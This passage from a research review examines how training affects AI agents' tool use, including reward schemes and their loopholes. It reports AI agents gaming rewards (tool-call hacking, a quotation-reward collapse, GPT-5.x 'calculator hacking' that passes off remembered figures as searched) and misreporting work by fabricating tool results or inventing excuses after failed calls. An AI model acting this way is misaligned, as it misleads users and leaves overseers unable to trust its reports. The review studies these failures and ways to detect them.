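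This is the best argument for wanting fewer calls. Compared with ordinary GRPO on the same data, the method cut calls per question by about 12%, from 1.13 to 0.99, while average accuracy barely changed, from 67.98% to 68.13%. On tool-beneficial questions, calls also fell by about 12% and accuracy rose from 75.90% to 77.20%. That rise is about four answers out of roughly 300, so it is better read as a sign of no visible harm than as an improvement. Accuracy rose more, from 47.59% to 61.45%, on questions where the tool had tended to mislead the untrained model.

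A cruder penalty, in which Zhao and colleagues treated every successful tool call as redundant, did more damage. Average accuracy fell by only 1.45 points compared with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on tool-beneficial questions fell by 5.22 points, to 70.68%. An engineer who looked only at the average could easily accept the penalty without noticing the larger drop.

Penalties are thus one of the few pressures that researchers have tested by deliberately varying them, and their effect isn't uniform. Another variant kept the redundancy estimate but applied the 0.5 penalty to every question, and calls hardly fell compared with ordinary GRPO.

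### Has the agent learned the skill or lost the tool?

Researchers disagree about whether a decline in tool use matters. One view is that the agent has learned to do without the tool, or has stopped making calls that rarely help. Su and colleagues interpret their chart agent's decline as efficiency. Ma and colleagues describe the narrowing gap in Qwen3-VL as a shift in reliance, in which the tool matters less as the model gets better at reading pictures directly. Zhao and colleagues' results also fit this view. Their model ended up making no tool calls, and its accuracy on tool-beneficial questions rose from 50.81% to 58.31%, although the labels for those questions came from a different model.

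Whether using the tool teaches the skill is less clear. Ma and colleagues also trained copies of the models without the tool, then tested all the copies without tools. The Qwen2.5-VL copy trained without zooming reached 64.4%, compared with 63.6% for the one trained with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%. These models seem to have learned from the questions, whether or not they could zoom. Kim and colleagues' scaffolding result points the other way, but the two teams used different questions and models, so both could be right about their own case.

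The opposing view is that an agent that rarely needs its tool can lose the habit of using it, and then fail in the rare cases that require it. Zhao and colleagues' results for ordinary GRPO seem to fit this view. Training raised average accuracy from 63.31% to 67.98%, but accuracy on tool-beneficial questions fell from 83.06% to 75.90%. But they had chosen those questions because the untrained model did well on them with the tool. Some of that success was presumably luck, so a later model would tend to score lower even if it had lost no ability. Ma and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They looked at 100 sampled cases where the model answered wrongly without zooming in, and judged that it should have used the zoom in 82 of them.

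To separate the two views, an evaluator would need questions that an earlier version of the agent reliably answered with the tool and rarely without it. The earlier version's baseline would have to come from fresh attempts, so that lucky successes that helped select the questions don't also count toward the baseline. The evaluator would then run the final agent on these questions with the tool switched off, with the tool available, and with a first call forced. If the agent now answers correctly with the tool off, it has learned the skill. If it fails when free to choose but succeeds when forced to call, it can still use the tool but has lost the habit of calling it. If it fails even when forced to call, it may no longer be able to use what the tool returns.

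An ordinary test set is a poor substitute because it may contain few questions of this kind. If 20 questions in 1,000 need the tool and the agent starts failing half of them, its score drops by one percentage point, and a small improvement on the other 980 would hide that drop.

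## Does rewarding tool use prevent the decline?

A bonus for tool calls can keep an agent calling its tools, but it doesn't ensure that the agent uses the results. In one direct test, a bonus raised an image agent's tool-use rate to 100%, while its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Other researchers have tried basing rewards on closer checks of the calls, but an agent that searches a database learned to pass several of these checks while getting little from its searches.

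### Two kinds of bonus

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom without first giving it worked examples. In early attempts, the model was reluctant to zoom and often chose unhelpful regions when it did. They therefore selected training questions on which zooming could help, and added a bonus to the reward:

R = R_acc + R_format + 𝟙[R_acc > 0] · R_tool

R_acc rewards a correct answer, and R_format penalises badly structured output. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An attempt earns the bonus R_tool only if it zooms at least once and ends in a correct answer.

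Even a small bonus can make training favour tool use. The agent in the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.55 when it calls its tool and 0.58 when it answers directly. If a correct answer earns an extra 0.1 when the agent has called the tool, the expected reward for calling rises to 0.55 × 1.1, or 0.605, and training makes calls more common. Unless the success rates change, this continues until the agent calls its tool every time. The bonus also favours calls on questions where the tool makes no difference.

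GRPO can magnify the bonus for zooming on easy questions. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct, and the four that zoomed get a reward of 1.1 while the other four get 1.0. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards within the group, it penalizes the four correct answers that didn't zoom as much as it would penalize four wrong answers in a group that was half right.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, pay for tool use only while it is scarce. Their model could zoom into images and select frames from videos, and it had practised on 7,500 worked examples. Ordinary training for right answers still taught it to bypass these tools. Their reward is

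r′ = r + α · max(H − ρ, 0) · 𝟙[tool used] + β · min(N − n, 0)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, ρ is the share of attempts at the same question that use a tool, and H is the target for that share. The attempt makes n calls and may make up to N without a penalty. The weights α and β set the sizes of the bonus and the penalty. If the target is 50% and one attempt in eight uses a tool, that attempt earns a bonus of α × 0.375. If four in eight use a tool, the bonus is zero. A wrong answer can also earn this *curiosity* bonus, so early failures with a tool are less likely to reduce its use.

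### More zooming, little more accuracy

Kim and colleagues applied both rewards to Mini-o3, the image agent that nearly stopped zooming under ordinary training. The DeepEyes bonus raised its tool-use rate from about 20% to 100%. Its accuracy on 3DSRBench was 59.9% with the bonus and 59.2% without it, a difference of about 37 questions out of 5,250. With the bonus, it scored 74.5% on CV-Bench-3D, below both the agent trained without a bonus (76.7%) and the original Mini-o3 (77.6%). The bonus raised accuracy on radiology questions from 46.34% to 47.23%.

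The curiosity reward pushed the tool-use rate to nearly 100% within 20 steps, again with little gain in accuracy. The bonus disappears once the agent reaches the target, so a rate this high is surprising unless the target was also very high. Kim and colleagues kept the original settings and don't explain why the rate rose so far.

The additional zooms mostly cropped the same parts of the image. At step 40, the researchers sampled 50 attempts per training question and found that the agent trained with the DeepEyes bonus made roughly three times as many crops per question as the agent trained without it. But the average overlap between crops for a given question was almost the same, at 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without it, where 1 means identical.

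Kim and colleagues got their best result by encouraging varied output instead of tool calls. They added a term for *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The term's weight at each step was

λ = 0.03 · max(0.9 − h, 0)

where h is the current average entropy, so the term had an effect only when the output became too predictable. The agent reached 62.9% on 3DSRBench and 78.8% on CV-Bench-3D, and the overlap between its crops fell to 0.494. Its tool-use rate nevertheless dropped to about 3%.

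The same term didn't help an agent that could not zoom, which scored 57.8% with it and 58.1% without it. This supports the researchers' scaffolding explanation. For the agent that could zoom, applying the term for only the first 60 steps gave 62.5%, so most of the benefit came early. The 62.9% is that agent's best score during training, so it somewhat overstates its performance, but a lead of 3 points or more is harder to attribute to chance than the 0.7 points from the bonus.

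A bonus also fails to limit tool calls to the questions that need them. Ma and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that included a zoom. Their Qwen2.5-VL agent then zoomed more often on questions it would have gotten wrong without the tool, but also on questions it would have gotten right anyway, where zooming couldn't help and could make the answer wrong. The bonus had much less effect on Qwen3-VL, which could already zoom.

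One way to check whether an agent benefits from its tool is the *tool-on/tool-off gap*, its accuracy with the tool minus the same model's accuracy without it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) repeated the DeepEyes training with the released code and official settings, then tested the agent with and without the tool. The gap was +2.2 points, or about four answers, on V\*, a visual search test with 191 questions. On two sets of high-resolution images, it was −2.0 and +1.0 points. The agent could therefore apply nearly everything it had learned from training with a tool-use bonus even when it couldn't zoom.

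### Rewards with cheap solutions

Models can earn some rewards for tool use in easy ways that the designers did not intend. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images and was rewarded partly for how well it used its tools. An attempt with no calls got a perfect score for tool use, and the model learned never to call a tool. The developers changed the score to zero for no calls, full marks for one call and progressively less for more, and added a bonus for making at least one call. The model stopped avoiding its tools, but the new reward is highest for exactly one call, whether or not the model reads the result.

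*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports the opposite extreme in an agent that answers chemistry questions. One experiment rewarded the agent for the share of necessary calls it made and did not penalize unnecessary ones. The agent made 98% of the necessary calls, but it averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 would have been enough. About half the calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of attempts it reached its call limit without giving an answer. Adding a reward term for precision (the share of its calls that were necessary) fixed this.

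*Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term *tool-call hacking* for this general kind of failure, in which an agent's tool calls satisfy a reward but the agent doesn't use them as the designer intended. Dong and colleagues saw a milder version while teaching their agent to handle its tools. When they rewarded any tool call in an attempt, the agent made many redundant calls. When they rewarded only calls tied to the answer, it became cautious and explored less.

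### An agent that searches a knowledge graph

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, tried a series of rewards, each meant to fix the previous one's failure. Their main agent, trained with GRPO from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions using Freebase. Freebase is a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as named links, called *relations*, between *entities* such as people and places. Answering a question often requires following several links, as in "Where was the author of this book born?"

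The agent has four commands, or *verbs*. Two list the relations leading out of an entity or into it. The other two take an entity and a relation and list the entities at the far end, again in either direction. For the example question, the agent could list the book's relations, follow the one that leads to its author, and then follow the author's place-of-birth relation. Each entity has an opaque code such as m.0d3k14, and a failed query returns an empty list with no explanation. The agent can make calls in up to five turns per question.

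Sun and Kazakov measured *exact match*, the share of the 3,531 test questions on which the agent's answer matched the expected one after minor tidying. They also counted answers that were *correct via the tool*, meaning exact matches that contained, word for word, an entity that a tool call had returned. For several versions of the agent, they compared results with and without the tool on 500 questions. The agent made 16 attempts at each question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right.

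| Reward | Training step | Exact match | Correct via the tool | Calls per question | Tool-on/tool-off gap over 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1,250 | 0% | No figure stated | 0–1 | No figure stated |
| Stepwise | 500 | 32.5% | 0.03% | 1.0 | −0.4 points |
| Verb variety | 100 | 32.2% | 3.03% | 2.3 | +14.2 points |
| Verb variety, closer tie to the starting model | 400 | 38.4% | 3.77% | 3.0 | +11.4 points |
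| Quotation, at its peak | 250 | 39.5% | 9.57% | 3.0 | No figure stated |
| Quotation, after the collapse | 300 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | No figure stated |
| Verb variety after self-distillation | 500 | 40.0% | 5.81% | 3.0 | +11.5 points, on 200 questions |

The *answer-only* reward gave equal weight to an exact match and to word overlap with the expected answer. The agent ended up giving no answers in the required format. A second version with different training settings failed the same way, although the expected answer still appeared in 36% of its outputs. Sun and Kazakov suggest that correct answers were too rare early in training to teach the agent much.

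The *stepwise* reward gave further credit for valid calls, for querying a relation on the path to the answer, and for calls that matched the agent's stated reasoning. Exact match rose to 32.5%, but the agent made only one call per question, always with the verb that lists outgoing relations, the only one that never returns an empty list. Only one of 3,531 answers was correct via the tool. This is weak evidence that the calls were useless, because the verb returns relations and not entities, so its results could hardly ever supply an answer. Stronger evidence is that the agent solved slightly fewer questions with the tool than without it. The tool-use rate was still 99.6%, since all but 14 attempts included a call.

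The *verb-variety* reward gave half its weight to using different verbs, a quarter to calls that returned something, and a quarter to the answer. By step 100, the agent was making 2.3 calls per question and solving many more questions with the tool than without it. But the reward did not protect the format of the calls. By step 150, the agent was writing calls inside its private reasoning, and by step 200 the software could no longer parse them. Exact match was close to zero by step 250.

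### A reward for quoting the database

The fourth failure came from the *quotation* reward, which was meant to make the agent use what it retrieved. It kept the weight on verb variety and based a quarter of the total on the share of calls that returned an entity appearing word for word in the agent's answer, whether or not that entity was correct.

Training started from a fairly stable version of the agent. Over 250 steps, the share of answers that were correct via the tool rose from 3.8% to 9.6% (133 to 338 answers), while the agent kept making 3.0 calls per question. But correct answers that quoted no retrieved entity fell from 1,218 to 1,054, so exact match rose by only about one percentage point. Much of the gain may have come from the agent learning to quote the database in answers it could already give, since it was rewarded for doing so.

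Within the next 50 steps, exact match fell to zero and calls dropped from 3.0 per question to 1.0. The expected answer still appeared somewhere in 12% of outputs, down from 46%. The researchers had not changed any training settings, and the collapse happened in all four runs, each with a different random seed.

They suggest that the agent found a shortcut. If it makes three calls and uses an entity from only one of them in its answer, it earns a third of the credit for quotation. If it makes a single call, copies any entity from the result and stops, it earns all of that credit, even though the answer is usually wrong. Total reward was highest at step 300, after the agent had stopped answering correctly, so an engineer watching the reward curve would have seen reason to continue training.

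The collapse could also have gone unnoticed in the tool-use rate. At the peak, all but two attempts included a call. If nearly every attempt still included one call at step 300, as the average of 1.0 calls per task and the proposed shortcut suggest, the rate stayed near 100%. Calls per task and exact match would both have shown the collapse. Because the researchers checked every 50 steps, they also had a usable version from step 250.

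To test this explanation, Sun and Kazakov gave the quotation credit only to attempts that made at least two different calls that returned something. In three runs, followed to steps 300, 350 and 400, the agent kept making 3.0 calls per question and did not collapse. This is good evidence that the single-call shortcut caused the earlier failure, although the test used only 200 questions and does not rule out a later collapse.

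They also tried replacing empty lists with messages that explained what had gone wrong. Under the verb-variety reward, this helped the agent search and raised the best exact match from 34.0% to about 37%. Under the quotation reward, the loophole remained, and both runs collapsed by step 150, perhaps because the messages gave the agent more text to quote.

### Staying close to a working model

Two of Sun and Kazakov's remedies limit how far training can move the agent from behaviour that works. GRPO usually includes a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Making this penalty five times stronger kept the verb-variety agent stable beyond step 400, whereas the original had begun to fail by step 150. Across five penalty strengths, however, results did not improve steadily as the penalty increased.

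The other remedy was *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. The researchers ran the stabilised agent on the training questions and kept the 14,082 attempts that had a valid format and a correct answer containing a retrieved entity. They trained the original model to imitate these, then resumed reinforcement learning with the verb-variety reward. Exact match reached 40.0% and averaged 40.2% over four runs, slightly better than the 39.4% from continuing to train the stabilised agent without this step.

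The self-distilled agent solved 38.4% of a 200-question sample with its tools and 26.4% without them, with one attempt per question. This 12-point gap is about twice the 5.81% of answers that were correct via the tool. Some tool results may have helped without appearing in the answer. Removing the tools may also disrupt an agent trained to make three calls.

The same recipe failed when Sun and Kazakov applied it to another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Base. The share of attempts with a tool call fell from 44.4% to 0.1% within 50 steps, while exact match rose from 28.4% to 32.7%, and then to 34.5% by step 100. The agent stopped calling its tool even though three quarters of the reward depended on making varied calls that returned something. This case is closer to the hospital agent than Mini-o3 is, because the tool supplied outside facts.

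### Choosing what the agent learns from

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, combine a larger bonus with more careful selection of training attempts. Their image agent writes Python code to crop, enlarge or otherwise process a picture. It first practises on about 7,000 worked examples with at least two tool turns each, and then trains with the reward

R = R_acc + 0.1 · n · 𝟙[R_acc = 1]

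where n is the number of calls. A correct answer after four calls therefore earns 1.4, while a correct direct answer earns 1.0.

The reward can penalise a correct attempt for making few calls. If half the attempts in a group are correct after one call and the rest are correct after four, the one-call attempts earn 1.1 against an average of 1.25, so training makes them less likely. To limit this, the researchers generate twice as many groups as they need, discard attempts with broken code and groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, and keep the groups whose rewards vary most. These groups tend to contain both right and wrong answers, so a correct attempt with few calls usually still scores above average. The researchers also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

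The bonus clearly kept the agent calling its tools. Calls per attempt kept rising with it, but fell quickly and settled at a low level in a run without it. The agent trained without the bonus was slightly more accurate at first and fell behind after about 500 steps. Removing the selection by reward spread lowered accuracy early in training. The final agent scored 19.8% on TIR-Bench, a set of tasks that require several tool calls, compared with 16.0% for the model it started from, which is a modest gain for tasks built around tools.

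In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the worked examples rather than the reward. They gave one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B examples with one tool call, a second copy examples with two or three calls, and a third copy examples with at least four, keeping the total amount of text about equal. They then trained all three copies with the same outcome reward. The tool-use rate rose to about 75% in the first copy, fell to about 20% in the second, and dropped below 10% in the third.

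This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' work on mathematics, in which call-heavy examples kept tool use high. Hu and colleagues suggest that the amount of reasoning before each call matters. They had fixed the total amount of text, so examples with more calls had less room for reasoning before each one. The call-heavy examples averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before a call, compared with 623 in the single-call examples.

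They tested this by ranking the call-heavy examples by the average amount of reasoning before each call and keeping the top 320 of 2,000. They repeated these examples so that the model trained on about as much text as with the full set. After reinforcement learning, accuracy across five benchmarks was 69.75%, compared with 66.24% for the full set. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths reached 68.39%, so the reasoning accounts for perhaps 1.4 points of the 3.5-point gain. In a separate test, removing sentences from the reasoning in another filtered set lowered accuracy from 67.92% to 65.85%.

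The filtered examples improved the agent's use of its tools more than its unaided ability. Without tools, the agent trained on the full set scored 68.90% and the agent trained on the filtered set scored 68.57%. Access to tools lowered the first score by 2.66 points and raised the second by 1.18. The tool-use rate rose on some benchmarks and fell on others, such as chart questions, where it fell from 2.2% to 0.6%, so the improvement did not come from a general increase in calls.

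Hu and colleagues also had another AI model judge a sample of attempts. The share of successful code results that the agent interpreted and used correctly rose from 41.9% to 71.3% on one mathematics benchmark and from 58.5% to 84.2% on another. These figures depend on the judge's reliability, but they measure the right thing, which is whether the agent used the result.

### Reading a call count that earns a reward

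Even when the reward depends only on the answer, a high call count is imperfect evidence that an agent relies on its tools. The PRIOR agent that had practised on single calls used a tool in about 75% of its test attempts, yet its tool-on/tool-off gap was 0.02 points. Rewarding calls directly makes the count weaker evidence, because the agent can then earn reward for calls that don't help. If the tool-use rate recovers after an engineer adds such a bonus, the bonus has increased the number of calls, but the agent may still be ignoring the results.

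The same problem affects any other measure in the reward. Sun and Kazakov's count of answers that quoted the database became less informative once the agent earned credit for quoting it. A team that rewards some aspect of tool use therefore needs a separate test that isn't part of the reward, such as comparing the agent with and without the tool, and needs to run it on several versions of the agent during training.

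A drop in tool calls, however, is more alarming when the calls themselves are rewarded. When only the outcome is rewarded, the agent may have dropped calls that never helped. If calls are rewarded and the agent still makes fewer of them, as the Llama agent did, either the calls have stopped earning the reward or the agent has found another way to score. Both possibilities justify pausing the run to read some of the agent's attempts.

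## When do agents call a tool without using it, or claim a call they never made?

Agents tend to call tools and ignore the results when training rewards making the call but not using its result. Invented calls and results have been easier to trace to the software around the model, which may stop a call before it runs or pass on a useless reply marked as a success. Both problems occur in widely used and experimental models.

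### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI deployed in ChatGPT in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this *calculator hacking* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They classify it as reward hacking, in which a model earns training reward without doing what its developers meant to reward.

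Suppose a user asks what share of a country's budget goes to health. The model might type 212/1,480 into the browser, using figures it remembers, and present the answer as something it looked up. The log would show a browser call, but nothing from the web would support the two figures.

Williams and colleagues had another model, which could see the private reasoning behind each reply, grade real ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The grader found calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. The samples contained roughly 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The rates are low partly because the totals include replies that didn't use the browser.

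The broader category of misstating a tool's output or inventing a result was about six times as common as calculator hacking in both models, at 65.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking made up about 1% of GPT-5.2's labels for misalignment and evaluation awareness, and about 3% of GPT-5.4's. Its share may have differed in GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared.

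In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 public conversations between people and older chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and had GPT-5.1 write a new final reply to each. Calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in deployment. GPT-5.1 had not written the earlier replies, so it could not have been copying the habit from them. This suggests that the cause is the model itself or the software OpenAI runs around it, which was the same in both settings.

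Sheahan and Carroll write that the model "learned" to use search this way, which implies that training caused the behaviour. Rewarding browser calls regardless of their purpose could produce it, but neither publication identifies the reward involved.

### Research agents that ignore their search results

*Proof-of-Use* studies tool-call hacking, in which an agent's calls earn reward but their results go unused. Its subjects are research agents, which answer questions by searching several sources in turn. Developers often train them with the reward

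R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer

where R_format checks that the output, including any tool call, has the right structure, R_answer checks the final answer, and λ sets the balance. Neither part depends on the content of the search results, so an agent that already remembers the answer can ignore them and still collect the full reward.

The paper reports two signs of this in DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained with such a reward. The first is that the agent relied mostly on one tool. When the researchers retrained it with an extra source of information, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. Web search returns titles, addresses and short extracts, so the agent seldom read a full page. It was less accurate than the original agent on five of seven question sets. But an agent can favour one tool and still read everything that tool returns,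 so this is weak evidence that the agent ignored its results.

The second sign is more direct. When the researchers replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content" and left the surrounding structure intact, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next check. The paper describes this pattern as consistent across questions but gives only one example and no rate. The example stops at the agent's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the final answer would have changed.

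In the proposed remedy, the software gives every retrieved document or passage an identifier. From the second step onward, the agent must begin its reasoning by declaring whether the last result was helpful and, if so, which items it is relying on. The agent receives a citation reward of +1 if the declaration is well formed and consistent and any identifiers it cites exist, and −1 otherwise. This reward checks only the declaration's form, so an agent could get the +1 by citing any item on the list, whether or not it relied on that item.

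Another reward tests whether the agent's declaration depends on the evidence. During training, the software picks a step with a valid declaration. If the agent called the result helpful, the software replaces the cited text with unrelated material and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.6, and no change earns zero. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the software inserts an invented passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability of "helpful".

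The last part of the reward concerns the answer:

R_a = α · R_support + (1 − α) · R_correct

A judge model scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer (R_support) and whether the answer is right (R_correct). The weight α shrinks as the agent gets more answers right, which shifts the emphasis of training from support towards correctness. The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the basic format is wrong.

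The substitution test covers the agent's verdict on the evidence but not its answer. An agent could learn to recognise helpful documents and still answer from memory, and its answer would count as supported whenever a cited document happened to agree with it.

The trained agent did answer more questions correctly than the retrained DeepResearcher. Its accuracy, as graded by the judge model, was 4.2 to 10.6 points higher on all seven question sets. Word overlap with the expected answers was also 0.6 to 7.6 points higher. The worked examples by GPT-5 that the agent first trained on don't explain the gain, since a copy trained only on those examples scored 45.5% on one set where the full method reached 67.2%.

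The new agent was also less easily distracted. When the researchers added an irrelevant tool, DeepResearcher's score on one set of biomedical questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the new agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9. The new agent declared the result that contained only the word "content" unhelpful and tried another tool. This is encouraging, but training had rewarded the agent for something very similar, noticing altered evidence. The paper doesn't measure how often either agent's answers depended on its searches, so its evidence that accuracy improved is clearer than its evidence that tool-call hacking fell.

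### Reporting a result without a completed call

An agent can also report a result when no tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 finished models with simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather, managing a calendar and reading patient records. It labels an attempt as *fabricated* if the agent received no tool output but its final answer claims a result or action that required a tool. "Your appointment is booked for Tuesday" would count, but "I will check the calendar" would not. The label also excludes refusals, empty answers and unfilled placeholders.

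The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 11.0% for GPT-4.1-mini, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are probably underestimates, because the rule caught only about two thirds of the cases that a judge model flagged. Gemini-2.0-Flash's rate was 65.5% under the judge's labels, which Gurram treats as provisional until people check them. There is less evidence for Hermes and the other open-weight models, because only their final answers and step counts survive.

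In most cases, the agent had tried to make a call. The log shows that 469 attempts by the proprietary models received no tool output. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of output, filling in a predicted result for the tool. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the attempt without running the request.

The interface can affect how often a model calls its tools. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of attempts under this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format.

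The harness doesn't fully explain the behavior, because models behaved differently when no call went through. According to the judge, GPT-4.1-mini invented a result in 28 of 30 such attempts, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 29 of 120. The simulated tools probably don't explain it either. In a separate test of four OpenAI models on 80 tasks, the models gave a confident answer without a successful call in 13.8% of attempts with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

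Ordinary grading can miss these inventions. On one set of 306 attempts, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a text-matching grader and 5.6% when Gurram checked the model's calls and answers against the correct tool results. The text-matching grader accepted answers that merely mentioned the right city or event. Three human annotators also missed inventions when they labelled 100 attempts from another set of runs. By majority vote, they accepted eight answers that gave plausible results with no executed call. They could compare each answer only with a description of the task, so they could not tell that the results were invented.

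### When a tool returns nothing usable

Sometimes the call runs, but the tool doesn't return the value the agent needs. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that existed only in fictional internal systems, such as an account balance. The software forced the model to make a call and always returned something unusable, so the only honest answer was that the lookup had failed.

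A judge model sorted the replies into four groups. An *honest report* withholds the value and gives the real reason. An *unfaithful refusal* withholds it but invents an excuse, such as not having access to account balances. A *hedged* reply gives a value with a warning, and a *fabrication* gives one without a warning. The researchers count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest.

When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of replies (about 97 of 688) were dishonest, and nearly all of those were fabrications. Under a neutral prompt, 10.2% were dishonest. The type of failure made a much larger difference than the prompt did, as the table shows. Each figure comes from 86 questions.

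| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest, with the instruction | Dishonest, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error status | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout | Error status | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Redacted value | Success status, with a placeholder for the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted value | Success status, with unreadable text | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated result | Success status, with old information or an unavailable value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
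| Wrong structure | Success status, with the needed field missing | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Empty result | Success status, with no usable data | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Cut-off result | Success status, ending before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |

With the instruction, the model was honest every time the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, about 19% of replies were dishonest. The model did worst when the tool returned a placeholder or unreadable text instead of the value.

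The 45.3% includes cases where the agent repeated a placeholder as though it were the answer, as well as cases where it invented a value. A customer will notice a balance of "[REDACTED]", but an invented balance of $4,182.30 looks real. The published rates combine the two, so they don't show how often a convincing false value would have reached a user.

Outdated and empty results could be more dangerous in a hospital. Yesterday's potassium level looks like a current one, and an agent that reports it as current could order the wrong dose. An agent that takes an empty result to mean "no abnormal result" can give false reassurance when the search failed.

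Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9% by adding a short instruction to the prompt. It told the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and listed the cases that count as failures. With this instruction, 92 replies improved and one got worse. When the model was asked to verify the result but had no way to declare failure, the rate was 6.5%.

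However, every question in this benchmark had an unusable result, so a model that always wrote FAILED would look perfect. The benchmark can't show whether the instruction makes a model reject good results. A hospital would need to test that before relying on the instruction, since an agent that dismisses valid potassium readings has also stopped using its tool.

The status line also can't be expected to flag a valid result that answers the wrong question. Gurram's harness changed one detail of an agent's first call, such as replacing London with Manchester, and then ran the altered call. In attempts where every executed call was valid, the agents failed 186 of 277 tasks that the models had previously solved. They rarely repeated the call with the right detail. Many of these agents went wrong by trusting the tool's output, which is a different problem from disuse.

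### What training explains and what the log shows

The evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause is strongest for tool-call hacking, but it is incomplete. *Proof-of-Use* tracked DeepResearcher's calls during training and found that they became concentrated on fewer tools. It didn't run the blanked-result test on the model from before training, so the agent may already have been ignoring its tools' results by then. For calculator hacking, the evidence for this cause is that the behaviour appeared with a particular model and that OpenAI's researchers attribute it to reward hacking.

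Gurram, and separately Sethi and colleagues, studied trained models by varying the calls, prompts or tool replies without changing the weights. Reinforcement learning may have made these models more likely to invent results, but neither study compares versions from before and after that training.

The behaviours also differ in how easily a call log exposes them.

| Behaviour | What the log contains | How to detect it |
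|---|---|---|
| Result invented without a call | No executed call | Match each claimed result to an executed call |
| Value invented after a failure | A completed call, but no such value | Look for the stated value in the tool's reply |
| Corrupted or outdated value repeated | A completed call containing the same bad value | Check the value's format and date |
| False excuse for withholding a value | A failed or unusable reply | Compare the excuse with the reply and the tool's description |
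| Calculator hacking | A browser call containing a sum | Read the query |
| Tool-call hacking | A normal search, often with relevant results | Change the result and see whether the answer changes |

The first check must count only calls that ran. In Gurram's experiment, the models' raw output often contained a well-formed request that the harness never executed, so a program that searched the text for requests would have counted calls that never ran.

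Checking whether the stated value appears in the tool's reply catches an invented balance, but it misses a corrupted or outdated one because the answer still matches the log. It also misses a correct answer that the agent would have given whatever the tool returned, such as when the hospital agent that always orders 30 mEq happens to order the right dose.

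## Which agents ignore their sensors?

Several robot policies trained by imitation have relied on their joint readings when they should have used their cameras. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning makes an agent stop using a sensor. The clearest reinforcement-learning case is an agent that never had a camera, and its success shows only that the task can be done without one. None of the studies below tracks an agent that relied on a sensor early in training and later stopped.

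### Playing Atari from memory

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play Atari 2600 games, and researchers use it to compare reinforcement-learning methods. In the original version, almost every game was deterministic and began in the same state, so the same sequence of actions always had the same outcome. An agent could therefore earn a high score by memorising a good sequence and replaying it while ignoring the screen.

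*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits determinism in games. Like other reinforcement-learning methods, the Brute learns from the score by trial and error. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. It also records the screen, but in a deterministic game the screen adds no information beyond the past actions. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

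The proposed remedy is called *sticky actions*. At each time step, the game ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one:

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 0.75, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability 0.25

The game may not carry out the agent's chosen action right away. If each change of action has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, the chance that all 20 changes in a memorised sequence do so is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can see that it is a moment late and adjust.

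With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 in *Space Invaders*. The scores of DQN, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on the screen image, hardly changed, going from 3,501 to 3,123 in *Asterix* and from 673 to 687 in *Space Invaders*. Without sticky actions, the Brute would have looked like the better player of both games.

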